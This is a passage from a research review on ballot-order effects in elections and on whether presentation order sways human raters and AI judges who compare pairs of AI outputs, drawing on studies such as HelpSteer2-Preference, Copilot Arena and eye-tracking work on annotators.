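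Voters who favor the first name still seem to consider who the candidate is. California ballots list candidates' occupations, and Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first helped incumbents about three times as much as it helped other candidates. It helped educators running for education posts nearly twice as much as other candidates for those posts, and city employees and officials running for city council almost three times as much. Candidates who described themselves as lawyers, businesspeople or retired gained much less. Firoozi and Carney conclude that many voters look for the first name that seems qualified, a form of satisficing.

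Meredith and Salant found a similar pattern without using occupations. In races with five to nine candidates, first place added 2.5 points to the vote share of weak candidates and 4.4 points to that of strong ones. They argue that the difference rules out a simple model in which some uninformed voters always choose the first name and everyone else ignores order, since first place would then help weak and strong candidates equally.

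Part of the difference may be arithmetic, though. In the Bradley–Terry formula, adding 0.1 to an option's strength raises a 50 percent chance of winning to 52.5 percent, but a 10 percent chance to only 10.9 percent. The same boost from ballot position would therefore give a serious contender more votes than an outsider, even if voters never checked anyone's qualifications. This can't easily explain the differences between occupations, unless the candidates with relevant jobs were also much closer to an even chance. Still, a larger gain in votes doesn't always mean that ballot position influenced voters more.

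In Meredith and Salant's data, being listed first raised incumbents' chance of winning by 2.0 points more than it raised other candidates'. But the evidence conflicts on whether an incumbent's presence makes order matter less in the race as a whole. MacInnis and colleagues found larger effects in New Hampshire races without an incumbent. In California, Meredith and Salant estimated that the effect was 1.3 points smaller in open-seat races, but the difference was not statistically significant.

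### Who gains from first place?

The gain also differs between groups of candidates. In *Alphabet Soup* (2025), a study of California local elections, Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first raised vote share by 1.3 to 1.5 points on average. Among non-incumbents, the gain was 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white candidates, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). The gains for women and men, 1.5 and 1.3 points, were not statistically distinguishable. The researchers used software to infer ethnicity and gender from candidates' names, roughly as voters must when they know nothing else about a candidate.

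Their explanation is that first place makes a candidate more visible, which helps most when voters would otherwise overlook them. Among incumbents, who are already visible, they found little difference between groups. But the gap between what non-white and white candidates gained from first place also varied with the voters. In the least Democratic quarter of counties, non-white candidates gained about 3 points and white candidates about 1, while in the most Democratic quarter the difference was negligible. First place may offset negative stereotypes, or non-white candidates in Democratic counties may already have most of the support they can get.

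Some of the finer comparisons look unreliable. In presidential election years, the gap appeared mainly among women, with gains of 3.4 points for non-white women and 0.6 for white women. In midterm years it appeared mainly among men. The explanation doesn't account for this reversal, and dividing candidates by ethnicity, gender and election year will produce some striking differences by chance. Firoozi and Carney found that women and Hispanic candidates gained more than others, which supports Freeder and colleagues on ethnicity but not on gender. But the two studies can't really confirm each other, because they cover largely the same elections. Both use the California Elections Data Archive, as do Meredith and Salant.

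### Do voters tire as they go down the ballot?

Fatigue could matter between contests as well as within one. A voter who has already made 20 choices may have little patience for the next list of names. To test this, researchers need to compare the same contest at different points on the ballot.

In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) compared precincts in San Diego County. Some had more local races than others, which pushed later contests further down the ballot. When voters had more decisions to make before a contest, they were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or choose the first-listed candidate. They estimate that without fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8 percent, and 6 percent of the ballot propositions in their data (proposed laws or measures put to a yes-or-no vote) would have passed instead of failing.

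Matsusaka (2016), in *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections*, found no such pattern for propositions. In Texas, which has ordered its propositions by lottery since 1986, each step down the ballot reduced the yes vote by 0.03 percentage points across 240 propositions, with a standard error of 0.14. California does not randomize the order, and propositions near the top do better partly because the state lists proposals from the legislature, which tend to be popular, before most proposals from citizens. Matsusaka therefore compared the results of 242 California propositions with pre-election polls. In that comparison, each step down reduced the yes vote by 0.07 points. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

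These results conflict less than they seem to. Matsusaka reports Augenblick and Nicholson's estimate as a loss of 0.12 points per step, and both of his basic estimates are compatible with a loss of that size. Some of his more detailed analyses of the Texas data exclude it, including one that compared propositions within the same election. The two studies also measured different changes. In San Diego, the whole block of propositions moved down, while the Texas lottery moves a single proposition within the block.

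Matsusaka has a stronger objection to the claim that fatigue decided 6 percent of the propositions. The claim appears to assume that each proposition could have been placed ahead of every race for office, where none ever appeared. Besides tiring voters, an extra race might also change who votes or what they think about. His own data do suggest that long ballots matter. Each additional proposition on a Texas ballot was associated with 0.4 points less support for all the propositions on it. But the number of propositions is not random, so something else about those elections may be responsible.

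Yes-or-no propositions can't test whether the first name listed gains votes, which is the key result for position effects among candidates. Election timing offers a rough check, since local races that share a ballot with national ones come after more decisions and attract more voters who know little about local politics. Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first added 1.1 points when local elections were held separately and 1.5 when they coincided with a presidential election, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Meredith and Salant found a difference in the same direction that was also not significant.

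### When voters read meaning into the order

Voters who infer a candidate's party from ballot order can be wrong. Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, studied this in North Carolina, where ballots listed the parties of presidential candidates but, for years, omitted those of most candidates for statewide judgeships. A Democrat who saw the Democratic presidential candidate listed second might assume that the second judicial candidate was also a Democrat. The researchers call it a flip when the judicial candidates' parties are in the opposite order from the presidential candidates' parties.

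In 2016, the ballot listed Donald Trump first in the presidential race but listed the Republican judge, Robert Edmunds, second in the race for the state's Supreme Court, which had no party labels. Edmunds won only 24 of the 76 counties that Trump carried. In five lower-court races on the same ballot that did have party labels, the Republican candidates each won at least 87 percent of Trump's counties.

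Arlotto and colleagues analyzed 13 judicial races without party labels between 2004 and 2016, six of which were flips. They estimated how a flip changed a candidate's vote in each precinct, depending on how well the same party's presidential candidate did there. They then extended the results to a hypothetical precinct where everyone supported one party, to estimate the share of that party's voters who chose the wrong judge because of the flip. This share was 12.0 percent for Democrats (standard error 3.6 points) and 15.4 percent for Republicans (standard error 4.0 points). The effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis on 17 judicial races with party labels.

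Flips lowered the Democrat's vote in strongly Democratic precincts and raised it in strongly Republican ones, as expected if both parties' voters were following the order of the presidential race. Ordinary primacy can't explain this pattern, because five of the six flips put the Republican first, and primacy would have lowered the Democrat's vote in every precinct in those races. In an evenly divided precinct, more than a tenth of each party's voters may have chosen a judge they did not want, but most of these mistakes canceled out, and the fitted curves imply a net change of only about one point.

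The percentages are uncertain because the nearly 38,000 precinct results came from only 13 races. In a simpler analysis, the estimate was 16.0 percent for Democrats and 4.2 percent for Republicans, and the true figure for Republicans could easily be zero. The evidence that some voters used the presidential order as a guide is better than the evidence for how many did.

### How strong is the evidence for each moderator?

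A moderator is a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. In this table, "mixed" means that studies disagree or that another explanation fits the results about as well. "Weak" means that the evidence comes from one study with few cases or no random assignment. We would need evidence from people who judge AI outputs to know whether the same conditions influence them.

| Moderator | Order matters more when | Support | Reason |
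|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the candidates | Voters have little | Well supported | An experiment and election results agree |
| Party labels | The ballot has none | Well supported | Effects are larger in primaries and nonpartisan races |
| Public interest in the office | It is low | Well supported | Studies in several states agree |
| Number of candidates | The list is long | Well supported | Election results and a survey experiment agree |
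| Number of earlier decisions on the ballot | Voters have already made many | Mixed | Augenblick and Nicholson found an effect on votes for the first name, but comparisons by election timing are inconclusive |
| Incumbent in the race | There is none | Mixed | New Hampshire and California differ |
| Candidate's own strength | The first candidate is strong or seems qualified | Mixed | Some of the extra gain may be arithmetic |
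| Candidate's ethnicity | The first candidate is not white | Mixed | The average difference is clear, but it varies by place and its cause is uncertain |
| Candidate's gender | The first candidate is a woman | Mixed | Two studies of largely the same elections disagree |
| Ambivalence | Voters feel torn | Weak | One experiment, without random assignment |
| Cognitive skill and effort | Voters have less education or try less | Weak | One experiment, without random assignment, and indirect evidence from precincts |
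| Layout | Names are side by side | Weak | One experiment |
| Handedness | Voters are left-handed and names are side by side | Weak | One experiment with probably few left-handed people |
| Belief that order carries meaning | Voters take the order of one contest as a guide to another | Weak | A distinctive pattern, but only 13 races in one state |

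## How much does order sway people who compare two AI outputs?

There is little direct evidence on people, and it is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. In one experiment, crowd workers saw the same pairs of AI answers in both orders, and the results are compatible with a position effect between zero and about 20 percentage points. In a code editor that placed two suggestions in random order, programmers chose the top one 86 percent of the time, but the top one was also easier to accept. Some other figures look like position effects but don't measure them, either because one position may have held better answers or because the researchers shuffled the answers only after people had voted.

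### When one position may hold better answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA released for training reward models. Three to five paid annotators judged each pair of responses. They scored each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie.

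For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. Response 2 came out ahead in 41.6 percent of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5 percent. In the remaining 22 percent, the annotators disagreed and the average rounded to zero. Chance can't explain the gap, because Response 2 won 53.3 percent of the roughly 7,100 pairs that had a winner, with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

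Wang and colleagues suggest that the 5.1-point gap may reflect a recency effect among the annotators, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If the order had been random, the gap would be a fair estimate of the position effect on these averaged verdicts.

A small imbalance in how often the stronger model's response came second could produce this gap without any position effect. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one 70 percent of the time, whichever comes first. If the strong model wrote the second response in 58 of every 100 pairs, the second response would win about 53 percent of the time, as it did here. If the strong model instead wrote the first response in 58 of every 100 pairs, the same result would imply a recency effect about twice as large as the gap suggests. Without knowing which models wrote which responses, we can't tell how large the position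 effect was or even which position it favored.

The helpfulness scores don't show whether annotators preferred the second responses for their quality or their position. Response 2 scored higher in 39.3 percent of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9 percent, as we would expect if the second responses were better. But annotators gave the scores and preferences in the same task, so a recency effect could have favored Response 2 in both.

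Most of the gap between the two positions comes from slight preferences. Raters judged Response 2 slightly better in 18.5 percent of pairs and Response 1 slightly better in 14.8 percent. Response 2 won about 56 percent of the pairs with a slight preference, but only about 52 percent of those with a clearer one. This pattern suggests that order may mainly sway raters when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, but it would also appear if the models behind the second responses were often just a little better.

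Averaging the verdicts makes the gap even harder to interpret. If two annotators slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, the average rounds to zero, a draw. A position effect that changes one annotator's verdict may therefore turn a win into a draw, turn a draw into a win, or leave the result unchanged. Averaging cancels out the habits of individual annotators, but it can't remove a preference for one position that they share.

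Wang and colleagues call the gap small compared with the position bias of AI judges, which they put at 25 to 75 percent. This comparison mixes two measures. The figures for AI judges come from an earlier study that showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. The 5.1-point gap is the difference between two win rates in a single order. A judge could choose the first position both times in 25 percent of pairs and the second both times in another 25 percent, and the difference between the win rates would be zero.

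The effects of position and quality also can't be separated when the best answer is always in the same place. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked about 420 people to answer questions from existing tests, to see whether people and an AI model make different mistakes. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The dataset stores the correct answer first, so that answer always appeared as Option 1.

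On the 88 GPQA questions used for the main results, people chose Option 1, which was always the correct answer, 38.3 percent of the time. Guessing evenly among the four options would have given 25 percent. Participants could have reached 38.3 percent by knowing about 18 percent of the answers and guessing evenly on the rest, or by knowing nothing and favoring the first option. Xu and colleagues think the fixed position is unlikely to have affected their results much, but any primacy effect would have made people look more accurate than they were.

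These were test options rather than two AI outputs, so even a properly shuffled version would give only indirect evidence about chatbot comparisons. In another part of the study, which is closer to such a comparison, 46 people saw the two answers that the model GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Xu and colleagues observed that people tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

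This looks like primacy, but there are very few cases. Xu and colleagues were looking at questions on which most people failed to adopt a correct suggestion, and only seven of those questions came from the two tests where they noticed the pattern. If the model listed its top-ranked answer first, people also had a good reason to trust the first suggestion more. A study of position would need to put the top-ranked answer in second place half the time.

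### Shuffling before the vote and after it

Randomizing the order solves the problem of unequal quality only if the people being studied saw the responses in that random order. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined three existing collections of human preferences, one of them from Arena, into a dataset of 27,734 pairs. They randomly labeled one response in each pair A and the other B, then asked three AI models from late 2025 which was better.

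People chose Response B almost exactly half the time. GPT-5.1 chose it in 53.1 percent of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.2 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1 percent. The paper describes B as the second response shown, so these figures could be read as showing that order sways AI judges but not people.

But the people had voted before Wedgwood and colleagues assigned the labels. Suppose an arena's visitors choose the left answer 60 percent of the time, and researchers later flip a coin for each pair to decide which answer to call B. Half the Bs will be left-hand answers, which won 60 percent of the time, and half will be right-hand answers, which won 40 percent. B's overall share will be 50 percent, as it would be even if every visitor had always voted left. The human figure therefore results from the coin flips and contains no information about position effects in people.

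The AI judges, by contrast, read the responses in the shuffled order, so their shares do measure a position effect. All three models favored the second response. Because only two verdicts were possible, the effect is twice the share's distance from 50 percent, or about 6 points for GPT-5.1, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Gemini 3 Flash. The standard error of these effects is about 0.6 points, so none is likely to be due to chance.

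The same calculation would work for people if the data recorded where each answer appeared when they voted and the site had chosen the sides at random. It could detect a position effect of two points, about the size that researchers found in statewide primaries, if there were as many votes as Wedgwood and colleagues had pairs. Shuffling the pairs afterwards erases the original order unless the researchers also keep a record of it.

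### The same pair in both orders

A more direct approach is to show people each pair twice, once in each order. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* with 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They divided the workers into 25 groups of three and gave each group one question with 15 pairs of AI answers. Each worker judged the 15 pairs, then judged them again with the answers swapped, and earned $2.50 for the 30 comparisons.

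The workers saw the question and a reference answer, and had to choose which AI answer was more coherent in light of both, without the option of a tie. The same two texts appeared in both orders, so a difference in quality can't produce a preference for one position.

Koo and colleagues counted a judgment as order-driven if a worker chose the same position before and after the two answers were swapped, and so preferred a different answer each time. They report average rates of 20 percent for people and 32 percent for Vicuna, a small AI model from 2023.

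The 20 percent for people appears to cover only one of the two positions. The table describes its figures for order as the "worst performance", and the 32 percent for Vicuna matches the share of pairs in which it chose the first answer both times. The comparison with people leaves out the 17 percent of pairs in which Vicuna chose the second answer both times. If the figure for people works the same way, one position won both times in about 20 percent of pairs and the other in at most that share, so order decided the verdict in between 20 and 40 percent of pairs.

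The position effect depends on the difference between these shares. Let *F* be the share of pairs in which a worker chooses the first answer both times, and *L* the share in which a worker chooses the last answer both times. In all other pairs the worker sticks with the same text, and order makes no difference. The average effect of being first is therefore:

$$P(a \text{ wins} \mid a \text{ first}) - P(a \text{ wins} \mid a \text{ last}) = F - L$$

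If *F* is 20 percent, being first gives an advantage of 20 percentage points when *L* is zero, 8 points when *L* is 12 percent, and none on average when *L* is also 20 percent. If 20 percent is actually the share for the last position, the same range applies to the advantage of being last.

The same study also tested AI judges. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first both times in 17 percent of pairs and whichever came last in 6 percent, a primacy effect of 11 points. For InstructGPT, the shares were 14 and 24 percent, a recency effect of 10 points. Each model's larger share is within four points of the human figure, but the two effects go in opposite directions.

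The human figure could also come mostly from guessing. A worker who chooses at random will pick the first answer both times in about a quarter of the pairs and the last answer both times in another quarter. Koo and colleagues got 24 and 25 percent when they simulated random choices, both higher than the 20 percent for people.

Guessing alone could explain this result only if workers guessed on about 80 percent of the pairs and judged the rest consistently. That share is high, but a parallel experiment suggests that many workers did not read closely. The researchers added an irrelevant sentence about one of the two systems, such as "System B likes to eat apples and oranges." In 35 percent of pairs, workers both times chose the system it mentioned, compared with about 25 percent expected from guessing. When the sentence claimed that 85 percent of people preferred one system, the share was 47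 percent.

If some workers favored the first output and others the second, their habits would cancel out in the overall average and look the same as guessing. Separate results for each worker could reveal such habits. Showing some pairs twice in the *same* order would have revealed how often workers change their minds for no particular reason.

Other features of the experiment could have made the effect look smaller than it would be elsewhere. Workers who recognized a reversed pair may have repeated their earlier verdict. The models ranged in ability from GPT-4 down to small open models, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Position may matter more when two leading models produce answers of similar quality.

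The interface limits how far the result applies to ordinary chatbot comparisons, such as those in an arena, where visitors can start with either answer. Workers in the experiment had to double-click one button to open System A's answer and then another to open System B's. System A therefore came first both on the screen and in time, so the experiment can't separate a preference for a side from an effect of reading order.

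### The top suggestion and the easier key

The clearest sign of primacy comes from Copilot Arena, a code editor plug-in that shows suggestions in random order. Chi and colleagues found that users chose the top suggestion 86 percent of the time, even though better models were no more likely to appear there.

Users accepted the top suggestion about six times as often as the bottom one, a position effect of 72 percentage points. The project collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even though frequent users may account for many of the votes.

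Position mattered far more than which model had written the code. In the main ranking of ten models, the strongest had an estimated strength of 0.07 and the weakest −0.15. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means the strongest should beat the weakest about 55 or 56 percent of the time. The actual difference in quality may be larger, because votes based only on position make strong and weak models look more alike.

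However, the top suggestion had the easier key, Tab instead of Shift+Tab. Tab is also the usual key for accepting a suggestion in a code editor, so experienced users may press it out of habit. Chi and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how long people took to choose. The median was 6 seconds for the top suggestion and 9 seconds for the bottom one. They concluded from this that people did not choose the top suggestion automatically.

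The timing makes a reflex unlikely for most votes, but it doesn't show that people compared the suggestions. In six seconds, someone can read a short piece of code, decide it's good enough and press Tab without looking at the alternative.

Another of their analyses suggests that this often happened. When people chose the bottom suggestion, they took longer if the two suggestions were similar, as we would expect if they were looking for differences. When they chose the top one, similarity had no such effect. This pattern fits satisficing, but it could also appear if people read the top suggestion first and kept pressing the key they were used to.

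Programmers in Copilot Arena also vote only as a by-product of writing code. They want something usable and have no particular reason to work out which model did better. If both suggestions are acceptable, it makes sense to take the easier one. If the top one is bad, they can ignore both and keep typing. The plug-in served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, so people evidently ignored most suggestions. The bottom suggestion may therefore lose a vote both when the top one is good and when the top one is so bad that the programmer stops reading.

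The 86 percent figure is good evidence of how much the top position helped a suggestion in this editor, given its keys and its users' habits. It does not show how much of that advantage came from being read first. Researchers could test this by assigning Tab to the top suggestion for some users and to the bottom one for others. If most people chose whichever suggestion Tab accepted, convenience would explain most of the effect. That part of the effect should be much smaller in a chatbot arena with two equally large buttons, although people could still habitually click on one side.

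### Are raters more or less susceptible than voters?

We can't yet answer this question from the evidence. The range of zero to 20 points from the crowd-work experiment includes nearly all the ballot effects described earlier, from presidential elections to obscure judgeships, as well as the overall effect in the survey experiment with two invented candidates. The Copilot Arena figure is far outside the range, but its users have to press an extra key to choose the second output, which has no equivalent on a ballot.

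The table compares these effects on the rating scale introduced earlier. The last column shows how many points stronger an option would appear than an equally good rival if it always had the favored position and the effect were the same in every comparison.

| Who chose | Position effect in percentage points | Direction | Apparent lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| California voters, two candidates without party labels (Ho and Imai) | 4.0 | Primacy | 14 |
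| Survey participants, two invented candidates (Kim, Krosnick and Casasanto) | About 15 | Primacy | About 53 |
| Crowd workers, two AI answers (Koo and colleagues) | 0 to 20 | Not reported | 0 to 70 |
| Programmers, two code suggestions (Chi and colleagues) | 72, including the easier key | Primacy | 315 |
| Three AI judges, two AI answers (Wedgwood and colleagues) | 4 to 22 | Recency | 15 to 79 |

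If a site always put the same model first, an order effect at the upper end of the crowd-work range would greatly affect its ranking. That model would gain a 70-point lead over an equally good one, which implies that it should win 60 percent of the time. But the upper end is the largest effect the data allow, not an estimate of the likely effect, and it comes from 75 people judging answers to 25 questions.

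The direction is just as uncertain. Copilot Arena shows primacy, but part of it may be due to the keys. The gap in HelpSteer2-Preference may reflect recency, or it may come from the models instead. AI judges can't replace the missing human evidence because they also differ in which position they favor. In Koo and colleagues' experiments, 12 of the 16 models chose the first answer both times more often than the last, whereas all three of the newer models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested favored the second.

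## Do information, effort and fatigue matter for raters as they do for voters?

Information, effort and fatigue may matter for raters as they do for voters, but researchers have hardly tested this. Those who study these factors in raters seldom also measure the effect of order, so most of the evidence is indirect. The most useful data come from 300 people who compared pairs of AI answers while researchers tracked their reading. On average, order made little or no difference to their choices.

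### Information and expertise

Ballot position matters most when voters know little about the candidates. A rater who can't tell which of two fluent answers about tax law is correct may have little more to go on than a voter choosing between two unfamiliar names, even though the rater can read both answers.

Chang and colleagues created a similar situation in their webcam study. They picked topics that the crowd workers had probably heard of but did not know well, and the models seldom made errors the workers would notice. Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Presentation order may explain some of these choices, but so may personal taste or carelessness.

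Researchers could measure the role of information by giving background material to half the raters and comparing the position effects in the two halves, much as Kim, Krosnick and Casasanto did with invented candidates. Nobody seems to have done this with AI outputs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found a hint of primacy in a related task, where people who judged debates were more often right when the correct side spoke first.

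Experts should be less prone to order effects than lay raters because they can check more of what they read. Existing comparisons show that the two groups judge differently, but not that order affects experts less. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic messages. Agreement between the groups was typically 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares expert and crowd verdicts on pairs of AI answers and reports that three AI judges agreed with the crowd slightly more often than with the experts.

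More generous raters are not necessarily more easily swayed by order. In studies that randomized which answer appeared on the left, researchers could compare how often experts and lay raters chose the left answer.

### Near-ties

A rater comparing two answers of nearly equal quality is like a voter choosing between two candidates who seem equally good. If an answer's position ever decides the rater's choice, it should do so in these near-ties, because the rater has little reason to prefer either answer.

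The HelpSteer2-Preference data from Wang and colleagues fit this idea. Most of the second response's lead came from "slightly better" verdicts, which favored the second response in 18.5 percent of pairs and the first in 14.8 percent. However, differences between the models could also explain the lead.

Another problem with using the "slightly better" category to identify near-ties is that presentation order may already have influenced which pairs fall into it. If two responses are equally good and the annotator leans toward the second because of its position, the annotator will rate the second "slightly better". A fairer test would identify near-ties beforehand, for example from other people's ratings of each response on its own.

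Even with such a test, a larger effect on near-ties wouldn't prove that people judge them differently. As with strong and weak candidates, the same advantage from position changes more votes when the options are close. If being on the left adds 0.2 to an answer's strength in the Bradley–Terry formula, moving an answer from right to left raises its win rate by 10 percentage points when the two answers are equally good, but by only 3.6 points when it would otherwise win 90 percent of the time.

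AI judges show the expected pattern. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that GPT-4's position bias was more noticeable when it compared models of similar quality and could almost disappear when their quality differed greatly. No equally clear result exists for human raters.

### Forced choices and tie options

Forcing raters to choose should enlarge the position effect, because people with no preference have to pick a side anyway. If a rater is indifferent in a share *t* of comparisons and picks the left answer in a share *q* of those, indifference alone produces this effect:

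$$\text{position effect} = t(2q - 1)$$

If raters are indifferent 20 percent of the time and then choose the left output 70 percent of the time, order adds 8 percentage points to the left output's lead over the right. If they use a tie button in half of those cases, the effect falls to 4 points, or 4.4 points if analysts drop the ties and count only the remaining 90 percent of comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties in its analysis of how many votes a comparison needs. It treats this as a best case because votes for a winner carry the most information about which model is better. But some of those votes may still come from indifferent raters who chose a side.

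Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to keep annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder for small differences. If this works, annotators may find a real reason to prefer one response, which would reduce the effect of order. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of pairs. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons reveal finer differences than scores do, but a shared preference for one position could also produce some of this consistency.

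A tie option does not catch every close case, because a rater who stops after the first acceptable answer never finds out that the second is just as good. Others may press "tie" to avoid reading carefully, even when one answer is clearly better. Researchers have long argued over such options. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who chose "no preference" whenever a difference fell below a threshold. The option made the results more precise but understated the differences unless the statistical model accounted for it.

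In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students compare 720 pairs of AI answers. The students chose the first answer 43 percent of the time, the second 37 percent, and "no preference" 20 percent. The first answer's lead could reflect primacy, but Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the first answers were better. When the same students rated each answer on its own at a different time, they gave the top score to 23 percent of the first answers and 16 percent of the second. These separate ratings are good evidence for that conclusion, though they can't rule out a small position effect as well.

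Ties are even more common in arenas. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30 to 40 percent of votes in three arena datasets were ties. The gap between two models' ratings had little effect on how often they tied. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons whose prompts GPT-4.1 had labeled for difficulty and subjectivity, ties were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones.

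Two models of very different overall ability can give equally good answers to an easy question with one correct answer. Anyone looking for order effects in near-ties should therefore compare the answers, not the models' ratings.

Leaving a contest blank is the closest thing in an election to voting for a tie. Both options let people without a preference avoid choosing at random, but some of them still pick a candidate or a model. In San Diego County, longer ballots led to more abstentions and more votes for the first candidate listed. A blank doesn't change the candidates' shares of the vote, but rating methods often count a tie as half a win for each model, which brings the models' ratings closer together.

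Voters may also use these options more over time. Chen and colleagues observed that the share of "both are bad" votes rose as the share of votes for a winner fell, while the share of ties stayed flat. If the lost votes for a winner came disproportionately from people with no clear preference, the position effect could shrink even if nobody became less susceptible to order.

### How much do raters read?

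The satisficing explanation assumes that people stop once they find an acceptable option. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded what annotators read. They recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of AI answers. The 1,000 pairs came from a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, and three people judged each one. The researchers randomized which answer was on the left. The text stayed blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, which showed where they were reading and for how long.

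In 54 percent of trials, people went back to the prompt or an answer they had already left. They reread the answer they chose in 38 percent of trials and the one they rejected in 25 percent. They skipped an average of 22 words in the rejected answer and 16 in the chosen one, mostly near the end of an answer and rarely at the beginning.

Participants moved between the prompt and the two answers an average of 2.5 times per trial. Going from the prompt to one answer and then the other takes two moves, so most people probably looked at both answers instead of satisficing between them. They saved effort by not finishing answers, particularly those they were going to reject. This favors answers with strong openings, whichever side they are on.

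De Langis and colleagues found no preference for the first or second answer (p = 0.593). If their test compared all roughly 2,940 usable votes with an even split, the position effect was about one percentage point, with a standard error of 1.8, so an average effect of more than about five points in either direction is unlikely. This range is much narrower than the zero to 20 points from the crowd-work experiment described earlier. It excludes an effect as large as the one in the survey with invented candidates, but not the two to four points typical of statewide primaries and contests without party labels.

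The result is particularly informative because many of the pairs seem to have been hard to judge. Agreement between annotators was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people always chose by position when pairs were close, the effect should have been larger. However, annotators with opposite position preferences could have canceled each other out, and the low agreement may partly reflect differences in taste rather than difficulty.

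The conditions also favored careful reading. The instructions asked people to read both answers carefully, and moving a mouse over blurred text slowed them down. The answers averaged only about 136 words, and the researchers left out the longest items. Chang and colleagues found that on long answers, people spent more of their time on the early part and advanced more slowly. A rater who loses patience with a long first answer may barely start the second, which could produce primacy, while a rater who finishes both may remember the second better, which could produce recency. Neither study measured which happens more often.

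Choosing the answer read last is poor evidence of a recency effect, because annotators may decide first and then reread their choice. Of the annotators who reread anything, 74 percent returned last to the answer they chose, probably to check it before submitting. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study of 24 people, similarly found that participants read preferred and rejected answers differently.

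Some users make less effort. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses votes from Copilot Arena only when the programmer accepted the second suggestion, because people who accept the first, which is shown on top, may never have looked at the second. This rule discards most of the votes, since 86 percent of users' choices went to the first suggestion. The second suggestion wins every remaining vote, so those votes can't be used to measure how much order mattered.

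A few raters may ignore the texts and keep clicking on one side. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) looked for such people among 346 crowd workers who had judged which of two texts was harder to read. It identified six, four of whom favored the left and two the right. Together they chose left 63 times and right 52 times, so their habits had almost no net effect on the 8,000 comparisons. But workers averaged only 23 comparisons each, so the method could detect only strong habits. In a separate task, one worker chose the left image all 90 times.

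### Do tired raters rely more on order?

Judging dozens of pairs in a row resembles working through a long ballot, and a tired rater might start settling for the first answer or clicking on the same side. No study of AI outputs has shown this. Some evidence, mostly from other tasks, suggests that the quality of raters' work declines.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who gave 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, labels such as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also began giving the same label to more tweets in a row, which may mean they were labeling with less thought. In a comparison of AI answers, the equivalent would be a run of votes for one side.

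Fatigue is only one possible cause of the decline in agreement. The later batches fell close to exams and the end of the semester, and the students spread their work over more days. When all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, their agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. They were supposed to label independently, but such high agreement might mean that they sometimes worked together. If so, part of the later decline would be due to less contact between them. The biggest increase in speed came early, while agreement was still high, so working faster did not explain the decline.

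*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that, in side-by-side comparisons of AI answers, quality fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators had to pick one answer and by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale. Each group had only five annotators, so the difference between the two formats could easily be due to differences between the annotators.

Earlier items can affect a rater who isn't tired. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed that several very subjective texts in a row made the next one seem more objective. Earlier questions about the same item can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes research in which annotators found offensive language in 40.0 percent of tweets when they answered two questions on one screen, but in 33.8 percent under one of the question orders tested. Both examples involve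 labels or scores rather than comparisons, where a shift in standards should affect the two answers more equally.

Fatigue is probably a smaller problem in public arenas than in paid annotation. The Chatbot Arena log that Chen and colleagues used contains about 1.8 million votes from 492,000 network addresses, or fewer than four per address on average over 15 months. But the most active 1 percent of addresses cast 22 percent of the votes on unchanged pairs. Among votes cast in the same month, those from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". An address's votes could be weeks apart, so the difference may reflect experience instead of tiredness.

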